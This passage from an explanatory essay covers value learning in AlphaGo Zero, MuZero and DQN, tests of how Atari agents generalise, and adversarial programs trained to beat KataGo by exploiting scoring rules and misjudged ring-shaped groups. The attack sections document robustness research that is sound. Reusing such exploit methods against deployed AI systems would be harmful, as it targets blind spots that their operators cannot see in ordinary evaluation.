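This stability has several plausible explanations. The value targets were still real game results, so they kept correcting the network. If it overrated a type of position, the search would steer games towards that position, and the losses that followed would lower the network's estimate of it. The policy targets came from a player stronger than the network, so they usually pointed towards better play. A new network also had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the previous best one before it was used to generate training games.

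The last precaution is probably not essential, since MuZero, a later program, always played with its latest network. No theorem guarantees that the whole cycle works. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) points out that the search improves on the network only if the values it uses are accurate enough. A bad value network could produce bad policy targets even though it was trained on real game results.

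To test the network design separately, the researchers trained four versions on the same set of self-play games. Two had the older convolutional design, and two had residual connections, which add a block's input to its output and make deep networks easier to train. In each pair, one version used separate networks for moves and values, and the other combined them. Residual connections raised the program's rating by more than 600 points, and combining the networks added about 600 more.

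Combining the move-prediction and value networks into one made the move predictions slightly worse but the value predictions better. The team attributes the benefit partly to one network taking less computation than two, but more to the fact that learning both tasks produces features useful for both. This fits their result on human games, where a combined network avoided memorising the winners.

AlphaGo Zero trained on whole games, which had caused memorisation in 2016. Each self-play game supplied an average of about 290 training samples, all labelled with that game's result. But the data kept changing, because the program sampled only from the latest 500,000 games, and the network also had to predict a separate search result for each position. Independent game results were still scarce. *Targeted Search Control* argues that this scarcity can slow the learning of values, and therefore the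 improvement of the policy, because a game supplies a new policy target at each move but only one result.

The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days and reached a rating of 5,185. Without search, always playing the move its network considered most probable, it had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the version that beat Fan Hui using search on 176 graphics processors. The new network had learned much of what the old program found by searching, but search still added more than 2,000 points.

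A recent chess program shows the same pattern in more detail. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained a network with 6.3 million weights by this method in two and a half days on eight graphics processors. Its rating was about 1,660 without search, 2,460 with 100 simulations per move, 2,930 with 1,000, 3,110 with 10,000 and 3,250 with 100,000. The first 100 simulations added about 800 points, while the last tenfold increase added fewer than 150.

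### Strong play with wrong values

DeepMind extended the method from Go to chess and shogi in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). The more general program, AlphaZero, used almost the same settings for all three games but trained a separate network for each. It still learned its values from final results, with draws now counting as 0.

The final result of a game can be a misleading label for a position in it. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) tested this in Connect Four and Chomp, a game in which players take turns removing squares from a grid. The study had a source of correct answers for both games. In some training games, a player in a theoretically lost position won because the opponent missed the winning line. The network then learned that the losing position was good.

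This label is a valid measure of how the two players perform, which is what the value network is supposed to predict. It is wrong only as a measure of perfect play. That error should shrink as the players improve, but a mistake that both players keep making will not show up in the results.

*Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (2023) examined every legal position of a small game that ends in a tie under perfect play. AlphaZero quickly learned to play the game perfectly, yet many of its value estimates were wrong. For some positions, the squared error was above 3.5. If the true value is 1, a win, an error that large means AlphaZero's estimate was below −0.87, so it rated a winning position as almost certainly lost.

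A program can play perfectly even if its value network misjudges some positions, because a good player never reaches most legal positions. Self-play does little to correct the network's values for positions it doesn't reach, and the search can avoid some of the errors that remain. Winning games is therefore weak evidence that a value network is accurate across all legal positions.

The evidence is better for positions that occur in ordinary expert play. The three-day version of AlphaGo Zero predicted the winners of professional games with an error of 0.177. A network of the same design trained on human games had an error of 0.207, even though it was better at predicting the professionals' moves. AlphaGo Zero's values had therefore generalised to positions from human games. However, these positions came from sensible play between strong players who were not trying to exploit the network's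 weaknesses.

### MuZero and the return of bootstrapping

Monte Carlo targets require a finished game, which can be inconvenient even in board games. Braun's chess program stops very long games and estimates their value with a final search. That search uses the network's own evaluations, so if the network overrates a certain kind of endgame, the search will probably overrate it too, and training will then reinforce the mistake. Braun reports a failure of this kind, caused by using search values in place of missing results.

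Waiting for the end of a game is much less practical on Atari, where a game can last 30 minutes, with rewards throughout. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) extended AlphaZero's method to these games with MuZero, which also learns a model of how each game works. One part of its network turns the screen or board into a list of numbers. Another predicts how an action will change those numbers and what reward it will bring. A third predicts the policy and value from the numbers. MuZero can therefore search ahead without knowing the rules, and its model needs to predict only what matters for planning, not every pixel.

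In Go, chess and shogi, MuZero's value target is the final result, as in AlphaZero. In Atari, it is ten steps of observed reward plus the value that a search gave to the position reached after them:

z = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γ⁹r₁₀ + γ¹⁰ν

Here ν (nu) is the search value, and γ is 0.997. The search value has a weight of 0.997¹⁰, or about 0.97, so the target still depends heavily on an estimate. MuZero also trains on stored games from earlier versions of itself, so on Atari it combines all three parts of the deadly triad.

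After 20 billion frames of play per game, MuZero's median score across 57 Atari games was 2,041% of the human level. It beat the previous best agent, R2D2, which used Q-learning, on 42 of the games, but scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge.

Several features of MuZero probably helped keep its values stable. It counts ten real rewards before adding an estimate, which was the most effective stabiliser in van Hasselt and colleagues' experiments with DQN. It also compresses the scale of Atari values and represents them as probabilities over 601 bins, which Schrittwieser's team found more stable than using squared error. MuZero stores each search value when it plays the game, and later updates to the network do not change the stored value, so it works somewhat like the output of a target network.

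A second version, MuZero Reanalyze, learns more from each game by searching old positions again with newer weights. Since that would make the value targets move with the network, the researchers added a target network like DQN's. They also used five real rewards instead of ten in each value target and gave the value error a quarter of its normal weight, partly to avoid overfitting. With 200 million frames per game, Reanalyze reached a median of 731% of the human level, compared with 231% for Rainbow.

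Schrittwieser and colleagues tested how much search matters by training a network the same size as MuZero's with Q-learning on Ms. Pac-Man. The Q-learning version matched R2D2's final score, but it learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. They suggest that search gives better training signals than Q-learning's biased and noisy targets. The result fits that explanation, but it comes from one game, and the Q-learning version also played without search, which could explain part of the gap.

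After training, search helped MuZero much less on Atari than in Go. It kept getting stronger at Go with searches up to 100 times longer than those used in training. Its Atari scores improved only slightly with more search and levelled off at around 100 simulations per decision, and it played well with only one. The learned model may be less accurate for Atari, or the games may require less precise planning.

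DeepMind has since used the same approach outside games. Dean counts AlphaProof, which solves olympiad mathematics problems, among the specialised versions of AlphaGo's method. AlphaProof writes its proofs in a formal language, and a proof checker determines whether they are correct, much as the rules of Go determine who has won. The check on a finished proof does not depend on any value estimate, so an overconfident network cannot make a wrong proof count as a success.

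## Tests of generalisation in Atari: altered games, new levels and other agents' data

DeepMind tested DQN on the same unmodified games it had trained on, so DQN's scores are weak evidence of how well it would play an altered game or judge situations that another player had reached. Later experiments tested both abilities, and DQN usually did badly.

### Maps of the last hidden layer

Mnih and colleagues offered some evidence that DQN generalises. They let the agent play Space Invaders for two hours and recorded the 512 outputs of its last hidden layer for each screen. They then used t-SNE to arrange the screens on a two-dimensional map, placing those with similar outputs close together, and coloured each point by the value DQN predicted for that screen.

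Screens that look alike tended to be neighbours on the map. But DQN also gave similar outputs to some screens that look different but have similar values. For example, some screens from late in a level were close together on the map despite having different orange bunkers, which shelter the player but hardly matter by then. DQN gave high values both to screens full of aliens and to almost empty ones, because clearing the last aliens brings a new full screen. Partly cleared screens had lower values.

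Some of this pattern follows from the network's design, because DQN computes its values directly from these 512 outputs, and two screens with nearly the same outputs must have nearly the same values. The colours are DQN's predictions, so the map can't show whether those predictions were right. It does show that DQN had learned to treat some different-looking screens as alike.

A second map added screens from 30 minutes of human play. The human's screens and DQN's formed overlapping clusters, and Mnih and colleagues concluded that DQN's features generalise to data from other policies. But they also took the overlap as a sign that DQN and the human passed through similar sequences of states. If so, many of the human's screens resembled ones DQN had already encountered, which makes this a weak test. DQN had done worse in the 2015 test where it took over partway through a professional's games.

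### Memorised action sequences

Because the Atari emulator is deterministic, an agent can score well just by memorising a good sequence of actions. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with a program called the Brute. It stores every sequence it has tried in a tree, repeats the best one found so far, and occasionally takes a random action to look for a better one. It cannot apply what it learns to a new situation, yet an earlier study found that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

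To detect memorisation, Machado and colleagues introduced the random action repeats that are now standard in Atari tests, with a 25% chance of a repeat on every frame. The average delay is only a third of a frame, but it varies unpredictably, so a memorised sequence soon gets out of step with the game. The table shows average scores near the end of 50 million frames of training:

| Game | Brute, no repeats | Brute, random repeats | DQN, no repeats | DQN, random repeats |
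|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

The Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%, so DQN's success in these games does not depend on replaying a fixed sequence of actions. But Machado and colleagues trained separate agents with and without random repeats. Their result shows that DQN can learn in a slightly unpredictable game and leaves open whether an agent trained without random repeats would cope with them.

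DeepMind's precaution, a random pause at the start of each test game, is weaker because the game is still deterministic after the pause. Programs like the Brute still do well. According to Machado and colleagues, the pause has no effect in Freeway.

Random repeats change only the timing of the agent's actions. The layout, the colours and the enemies stay the same, so an agent can pass this test and still depend on details a person would consider irrelevant.

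### Changing the layout

Kansky and colleagues ran an early test of altered layouts in *Schema Networks* (2017). They trained A3C, a deep agent that learns a policy as well as values, on standard Breakout and then tested it on new versions, such as one with a wall in the middle. Their program, which learns rules for how objects affect one another and plans with them, did better on every version. A3C had only 200,000 frames of training, a thousandth of what DQN received, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a fully trained agent would perform.

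Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent closer to DQN. The agent used Q-learning with three later improvements, including the double Q-learning target. The game was Amidar, in which the player moves around a grid, avoiding five enemies, and scores the first time it crosses each line segment. The researchers wrote their own version of the game so that they could change one thing at a time.

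In one example, they marked one segment as already crossed before the game began. This leaves the player slightly closer to finishing the level, but the agent's reward fell by a factor of about ten. Moving the player's starting position also greatly harmed the agent's performance. In both kinds of test, the agent mostly stood still and often lost without crossing any segments.

Four of the five kinds of change did not make the games much harder in themselves, since agents trained on the changed games from the beginning reached between 74% and 94% of the normal reward. When enemies were removed, an agent trained this way reached only 14%.

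Witty and colleagues also compared the agent's value estimates with the returns it later received. In ordinary games, the errors were small and roughly balanced between too high and too low. In unfamiliar states, the agent always overestimated, and the reward was lowest where the overestimates were largest. This happened even in states that can occur in the normal game, which the researchers reached by letting a person or another agent play first, or by making the agent take 10 or 20 random actions.

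Witty and colleagues' analysis of the last hidden layer was less encouraging than DeepMind's maps. They measured how far the layer's outputs for each test state were from its outputs for the training states. The agent did worst in the states that were furthest away, including those with a segment already crossed. A person would see these as ordinary Amidar positions, but the network's features for them were not close to those for any state it had learned about.

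### New modes and later levels

Many Atari cartridges came with several versions of a game, which the manufacturers designed for human players. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default version for 50 million frames and then tested it on the others without further training. For comparison, they trained new agents on each altered version for the same number of frames.

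They repeated the test with two forms of regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely. One was a penalty on large weights. The other was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training so that the network can't rely on a few of them. These are some of the results:

| Game and change | Default game | Altered game | Altered game, with regularisation | Trained on altered game |
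|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: some cars speed up and slow down | 31.4 | 15.8 | 20.6 | 29.9 |
| Freeway: more and faster vehicles, including buses | 31.4 | 0.2 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Hero: starts at level 5 | 9,034 | 82 | 117 | 1,425 |
| Breakout: bricks invisible until hit | 73 | 43 | 31 | 68 |
| Space Invaders: shields move from side to side | 699 | 259 | 456 | 754 |
| Space Invaders: aliens invisible until hit | 699 | 179 | 290 | 518 |

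In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores a point for each crossing. Going up and avoiding the traffic works in every version, but DQN had not learned a general rule for crossing roads. On the version with buses it scored 0.2, while an agent that repeats the best single action scores 5.0.

Farebrother and colleagues also tested DQN on the altered Freeway games throughout its training. In the versions with heavier traffic, its score rose and then fell, even as it kept improving at the default game. This pattern is typical of overfitting, which also occurred when AlphaGo's first value network memorised the winners of human games.

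Hero, a game in which the player explores a series of mazes to rescue trapped miners, provides a test on new levels. After training, DQN could get from level 1 to level 3 and sometimes level 4, but it scored very little when it started at level 5. Level 5 adds few new rules, so Farebrother and colleagues suspect that DQN had memorised routes through the earlier mazes.

Regularisation helped in Freeway and Space Invaders but not in Breakout, and the scores were usually still well below those of agents trained on the altered game. The gains in Freeway may also be overstated, because the researchers used that game to choose the strength of the regularisation.

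The regularised network was more useful as a starting point for further training. After another 50 million frames on the Freeway version with buses, it scored 25.4, while a new network scored 7.5 after 100 million frames. In Breakout with invisible bricks, the regularised network scored 96 and the new one 55. DQN could therefore reuse some of what it had learned, even though it could not play the new version immediately. In Freeway, part of the advantage may be that the trained agent already tended to go up, so it found rewards sooner.

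### Easier games and lower scores

An agent might fail at an altered game because the new version is harder. To rule this out, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, mostly made games easier or changed details that should not matter. They built HackAtari, a set of more than 200 variations that work by overwriting values in the emulator's memory. They tested DQN and several other agents that had trained only on the original games. One of these was IMPALA, which learns a policy and values from many games in parallel and uses a more complex network than DQN's. The table gives typical scores, calculated as interquartile means:

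| Game and change | DQN, original | DQN, altered | IMPALA, original | IMPALA, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: opponent stands still as the ball approaches the agent | 19 | −15 | 9 | 6 |
| Boxing: agent's boxer is red | 92 | −2 | 94 | −3 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball are red | 123 | 4 | 303 | 76 |
| Frostbite: ice floes are aligned and still | 5,431 | 198 | 281 | 0 |
| Kangaroo: no dangers | 9,669 | 19 | 6,244 | 0 |
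| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 | 602 | 3,652 | 631 |
| Space Invaders: shields shifted by three pixels | 4,173 | 475 | 11,514 | 8,252 |
| Star Gunner: flying enemies stay still | 59,269 | 235,031 | 166,881 | 878,106 |

In Pong, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball up and down, so its vertical position is a good clue to the ball's. Earlier work found that agents learn to aim using the opponent's paddle, which works in every normal game but fails when the opponent stops moving. A person looking at pictures of which pixels influence an agent might conclude that it is tracking the ball, because the ball is highlighted along with both paddles.

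In Kangaroo, the player climbs to rescue a baby kangaroo, collecting fruit and punching monkeys for points. Removing the monkeys makes the route safe but leaves fewer points to win, so some drop in score is expected. But DQN's score of 19 means that it collected almost nothing, even though the route was safe. Blüml and colleagues note that agents trained on the original game pursue enemies rather than rescue the baby.

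Some changes did not hurt DQN. Its score in Star Gunner quadrupled when the flying enemies stood still, and it did no worse in Breakout when all the bricks were red. IMPALA's average over all the variations was still above the human level, but it lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played.

Bootstrapped action values cannot be the whole explanation, because PPO, which chooses its actions with a policy network, failed in the same way. It scored −15 on the altered Pong and −1 on the altered Boxing, almost the same as DQN. Giving PPO simplified pictures that showed only the positions of objects raised its score on the altered Pong to 12. Such inputs mostly solved the problem of changed colours, but most changes to gameplay still caused large drops in score.

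### Whether the altered games are a fair test

These failures are arguably unsurprising, because the agents never saw any variation in training. Following the ball and following the opponent's paddle earn the same reward in every normal game of Pong, so the data does not favour either strategy. DQN is trained to estimate values accurately in one particular game, and nothing in that training indicates which features of the game a designer might later change.

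To show that the changes were manageable, Blüml and colleagues recruited about 130 people online. Each practised an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. Average scores rose clearly in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars that chase the player, and more in Ms. Pac-Man.

This shows that most of the changed games are not harder for people, but it does not fully answer the reply. People know from experience that a red ball bounces like any other ball. They also always played the altered version last, after more practice. They could keep learning as they played, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. A fairer comparison would let the agents train briefly on the new version too.

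The reply is less convincing for Amidar, because a grid with one segment already crossed follows the same rules and looks like a position from the middle of a normal game. Witty and colleagues also found overestimated values in states that the agent could have reached in the unaltered game. In those cases, the problem was that the agent's own play had covered too little of the game.

If lack of variety is the cause, more varied training should help, and it did in Amidar. When Witty and colleagues began each training game with up to 50 random actions, the agent's reward nearly doubled on every kind of altered game and on positions from human play. Training for longer without this variety made the agent generalise slightly less well.

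Another approach is to generate new levels automatically, as the test suites CoinRun and Procgen do, so that an agent can't succeed by memorising one layout. Blüml and colleagues caution that varied levels alone do not guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. A clue that works in every generated level can mislead an agent, as the opponent's paddle can in Pong.

### The tandem experiment

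Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a failure that occurs without any change to the game. They trained two Double DQN agents side by side. The active agent played the game and filled a replay memory as usual. The passive agent had the same design but different random starting weights, and it learned from the same minibatches in the same order. It played only when the researchers tested it.

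The idea came from a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who linked two kittens so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled their movement. Only the active kitten developed normal vision.

Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally did much worse than the active one, although both trained on identical data. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. After 100 million steps, their highest-valued actions differed in more than three quarters of states on average. In about 12 games, the passive agent greatly overestimated some values, and these errors grew during training.

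Bootstrapping made the passive network's errors larger but was not their main cause. Because bootstrapping can spread one overestimate to other states, Ostrovski and colleagues tested its effect by training the passive network on the active network's targets. The passive network then no longer overestimated its values relative to the active one, but its scores improved only a little, except in the easiest games.

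The researchers then designed a version that should have been easier. They trained one agent normally, froze it, and made a copy with identical weights. The frozen agent kept playing, and the copy continued to train on that play. The copy started out playing well, and its data came from the same policy it started with, but its scores soon collapsed in all but the easiest games.

The copy's play also collapsed when it learned from Monte Carlo targets, even though its error on the data fell. These targets involved no bootstrapping and no maximum over noisy estimates, and, at least at the start, the policy being evaluated was the same one that produced the data. The problem is therefore different from the divergence in Baird's counterexample, and remedies for the deadly triad would not necessarily solve it.

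A network can have a low average error on its training data and still play badly. Suppose the best action in some state is worth 10 and another is worth 8, but the network values them at 10 and 12. If the frozen agent takes the second action only 2.5% of the time, the network's error of 4 on that action adds 0.4 to the mean squared error (0.025 × 4²). Yet an agent that acts on these values will choose the wrong action nearly every time. The theorems on linear value learning allow this too, because they also weight each error by how often it occurs in the data.

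An active agent would try the overrated action, receive less reward than it predicted and store that experience. Further training would then lower the estimate. The passive agent cannot correct its estimates this way, because its mistakes do not affect what the active agent does next. It keeps learning mostly about actions that it might not choose itself.

Several further tests support this explanation:

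- When the researchers replaced part of the passive agent's training data with its own play, 10% to 20% was enough to reduce the gap substantially, and 50% removed it.
- More random actions by the active agent also helped, because they produced more data on moves it would normally reject. Random repeats of its previous action made little difference.
- Extra training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply learning too slowly.
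- Training the passive network to copy the active network's values for every action, including those the active agent did not take, closed much of the gap and in some games all of it.

The network's flexibility also affects the passive agent's performance. When the passive agent shared all the active network's layers except the last, and so trained only a linear function of the active agent's features, it performed about as well as the active agent. It did worse the more layers it trained itself. In small control tasks, wider networks reduced the gap between the two agents and deeper ones increased it. Ostrovski and colleagues suggest that deep networks may be more likely to extend simple patterns to actions that are rare in their training data.

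Pong was an exception, and the passive agent learned it well. The game has only three actions. In many states the player has time to correct a mistake, so the choice of action hardly matters and wrong values do little harm.

Ostrovski and colleagues propose that deep reinforcement learning is unstable on almost any fixed dataset unless something else constrains the network. The strongest evidence against a broad reading of this claim is a 2020 study by Agarwal and colleagues, who got good results from recorded play alone. Their dataset covered an agent's entire training run, about 200 times as much experience as DQN's replay memory holds. Ostrovski and colleagues think this difference in size explains the contrast, although the larger memories they tried mostly delayed the passive agent's decline. An agent may therefore not need to act on its own errors if the recorded data are broad enough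 to expose them. But acting is a much more efficient way to find them, because an agent that overrates an action will try it next.

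## Tests of generalisation in Go: hostile opponents and handicap matches

Playing an overrated move in Go reveals the error only if the opponent punishes it. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the program and misjudges the move in the same way. Outside opponents therefore test a learned value function more severely, especially if they look for its errors.

### Game four against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had won the first three games of the 2016 match and held a strong position in the fourth when Lee Sedol played move 78, an unexpected stone in the middle of the board. Hassabis (2016) reports in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* that AlphaGo answered with a mistake and that Lee won by resignation after 180 moves. According to DeepMind's account in NPR's *After three losses master Go player scores a win against computer* (2016), the value network's output was around 70% at move 79, just after the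 position had turned against AlphaGo, and fell sharply only at move 87.

AlphaGo's loss to Lee in game four proves little by itself, because a player who correctly estimates a 70% chance of winning still loses three games in ten. The delay is more informative, because AlphaGo searched ahead from each new position and its estimated chance of winning still took several moves to fall. But one game can't show how common such errors are, or whether an opponent could cause them on purpose. Lee couldn't replay the position, and AlphaGo won game five. Answering those questions takes thousands of games against a strong program that does not change between games.

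### Training a program to beat KataGo

KataGo, an open-source program first published in 2019, made this possible. It follows the AlphaGo Zero approach but also learns some extra tasks, such as predicting who will own each point, which speed up training. Volunteers supply much of the computing power. The project's website lists more than 95 million training games since November 2020.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. The adversary started with random weights and played against a frozen copy of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. In its search, it used its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength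 and learn little, so the researchers started with an early, weak version of KataGo. As the adversary began to win, they moved to stronger versions and then to versions with more search.

The first adversary exploited the scoring rules. KataGo trained under computer rules that give a player no points for an area that also contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The adversary left a few stones in KataGo's territory and waited for KataGo to pass. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game, and won on points. It won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Critics called this a technicality, but Wang replied that KataGo had trained under those same rules, so it was a real failure of the network.

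The researchers then blocked the trick by forbidding KataGo to pass while a pass could still affect the result. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. The researchers then trained a new adversary against it, using about 14% as much computation as KataGo's own training, and this one won by capturing stones. The table shows its results. A visit is one simulation of the search, and the adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

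| KataGo's visits per move | Passing rule added? | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The last two results come from only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance, but the fall from 97% is too large for chance to explain.

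The adversary is a poor Go player. It loses to human amateurs, so its training had not simply produced a stronger version of KataGo.

### Circular groups and the value network

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary places some stones that KataGo surrounds with a large ring of its own. The adversary then surrounds the ring from outside and fills the remaining empty points next to it. KataGo could usually save the ring with a few timely moves, but it plays elsewhere until the ring cannot be saved, and it loses the game as a result.

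KataGo's losses appear to come from errors in its value network, which predicts a win with more than 99% probability for most of a typical game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's value network makes less confident predictions for the same games, and they change much more gradually, so the board contains enough information for a network to do better.

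Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, so that the ring was complete in one and broken in the other. KataGo's internal signals were similar for both positions up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 differed sharply. Later training on circular positions changed these channels in much the same way as breaking the ring did. These results suggest where the network goes wrong on rings, but they don't establish what those channels compute.

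KataGo's developer has proposed that the network learned a local rule for deciding whether a group is safe. For example, each layer might pass a count of nearby empty points from stone to stone. That would work for nearly all groups, but in a ring-shaped group the count could travel all the way round and be added again. The network would then overestimate how long the group can survive.

Search is of limited help because it evaluates future positions with the same network. Suppose the network estimates KataGo's chance of winning at 99% in every position of an attack except the last, where the capture is obvious and the estimate is 0. If 5% of the simulations reach that last position, the average is still about 94%. With more simulations, a growing share follow the adversary's best moves and the average falls, but this helps only if it happens while KataGo can still save the ring.

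The results fit this account. With more search, KataGo evaluated decisive positions more accurately and the adversary won less often. Searching beyond 600 visits did not help the adversary, so it was probably not winning by looking further ahead than KataGo.

### The same weakness in other programs

Wang and colleagues next ran the adversary against two other superhuman programs without further training. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the adversary was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies, and a program that loses to amateurs should win virtually no games against either opponent.

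The attack transferred better when people carried it out. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, studied the adversary's games and learned to form and capture the rings without a computer's help. On a public Go server, Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that other people ran. Choi, in *Human Go Player Defeated Completely by AI*, cites a *Financial Times* report of 14 wins in 15 games.

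Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone handicap, which let it start with nine extra stones on the board. A human professional with that advantage would beat almost anyone. Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move, and other players have used circular attacks against several more programs.

In independent work using a different attack, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a private replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when the replica used 800 visits.

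### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a circular attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a KataGo network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. The new attack still used rings, but in a slightly different way.

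*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested this defence on later networks, along with two other defences. KataGo's developers had by then raised the share of special starting positions to a few tenths of a percent. A newly trained attack still won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*, gives its win rate at 65,536 visits as 27%. After the developers added positions from that attack, another attack beat the May 2024 network in 56% of games at 65,536 visits. The two attacks were trained differently, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that the later network was easier to beat.

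Another attack, which involved no ring, led the December 2023 network to give away two stones for nothing. The network apparently relied on taking one stone back, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position prevented this. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but worked much less well against deeper search.

The second defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round, Tseng's team trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary to beat the improved KataGo. About 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary, and the rest were self-play. The final version usually beat every adversary from the earlier rounds when it had at least 16 visits. The last adversary, trained after that final version, still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

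Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary that had no contact with the intermediate versions. Using less than 5% of the computation used for the defended program, it won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits. The arms race had made attacks that use little computation much less effective against deep search. The arms race itself took a lot of computation, because finding each attack took far longer than learning to resist it. In total, the attacks used 18 times as much computation as the defence.

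The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board at every layer. If the local processing in convolutional networks caused the problem, the change should have helped. The team estimated that the new program played at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits. An adversary trained against it still won 78% of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

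The transformer result makes it unlikely that convolutions alone cause the failure. But a transformer trained on the same kind of self-play games could still learn a simple rule that fails on rings, so the result doesn't rule out that explanation. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play training a likely cause, since the network only plays an opponent with the same strength and the same way of judging positions.

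All three defences worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against attacks that adapted. To a person, the new rings differ only in details such as their size or the stones inside them. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer cautioned against drawing strong conclusions from which variant a particular adversary happens to find.

The KataGo project released stronger networks in March and April 2026, after the published attacks, and training continues. The win rates above therefore do not apply to these newer networks. Their higher ratings don't show whether they are still vulnerable, because the ratings come from games between KataGo networks. If two networks both wrongly evaluate a ring as safe, neither will try to capture it, and their games won't reveal the mistake.

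### Shin Jin-seo's handicap match

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul. Shin received a two-stone handicap, so two black stones were on the board before KataGo's first move. The Hong Kong business daily 信報, in *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), reports that Shin had five hours for the deciding game, followed by 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had to play each move within 20 seconds.

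According to the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), KataGo also had to stop calculating on Shin's turns, and the two stones were worth about 17 points. After losing the first game badly, Shin opened the second with a long standard sequence that settled much of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points after almost five hours and admitted he had thought at one stage that the game was lost.

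Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. The South Korean daily 서울신문 attributes the win to a strategy of avoiding fights and playing for territory (*AI 바둑神 꺾은 ‘인간승리’…신진서, 카타고 상대 극적인 역전승*, 2026). The press accounts describe ordinary, careful Go and mention no circular group.

The margins suggest that KataGo was still the stronger player. If the head start was worth 17 points, KataGo made up 12.5 of them in the second game and 5.5 in the third. Shin may have given up some of these points deliberately, since a player who is ahead can trade points for safety. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, and the result might change if KataGo had more time. Pelrine and the others had already beaten KataGo with circular attacks, so PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* is wrong to describe Shin as the first human to defeat it.

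Shin, the best player in the world, needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by playing well, while Pelrine, an amateur, could give it nine and win by exploiting one mistake. Shin's match measured how far KataGo is ahead in ordinary play. KataGo's results there are almost no evidence of how it handles positions that ordinary play avoids.

### How a stronger player can lose to a weaker one

Amateurs beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, so no ranking from strongest to weakest can describe all three results. A rating summarises how a player does against a particular set of opponents, and KataGo's usual opponents don't try to trap ring-shaped groups of stones.

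Training has the same limitation. Suppose one self-play position in 10,000 contains a doomed ring, and the network estimates a 99% chance of winning a game that it goes on to lose. On AlphaGo's scale from −1 to 1, the estimate is 0.98 and the result is −1, so the squared error is about 3.9. Averaged over all positions, this adds only 0.0004 to the training error. AlphaGo Zero's error on professional games was 0.177, so an error this rare would hardly show. But such positions become common against an opponent who can produce a ring in every game.

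The high estimate may be accurate for self-play. If a copy of KataGo would never carry out the capture, the player with the ring does win nearly every time. The estimate becomes wrong against an opponent who would carry it out. The estimate at the start of Shin's games may have had a similar problem. The report on the deciding game gives Black a 99% chance of winning with the two extra stones. That figure presumably assumes that Black will play as well as a program, and Shin lost the first game with the same advantage.

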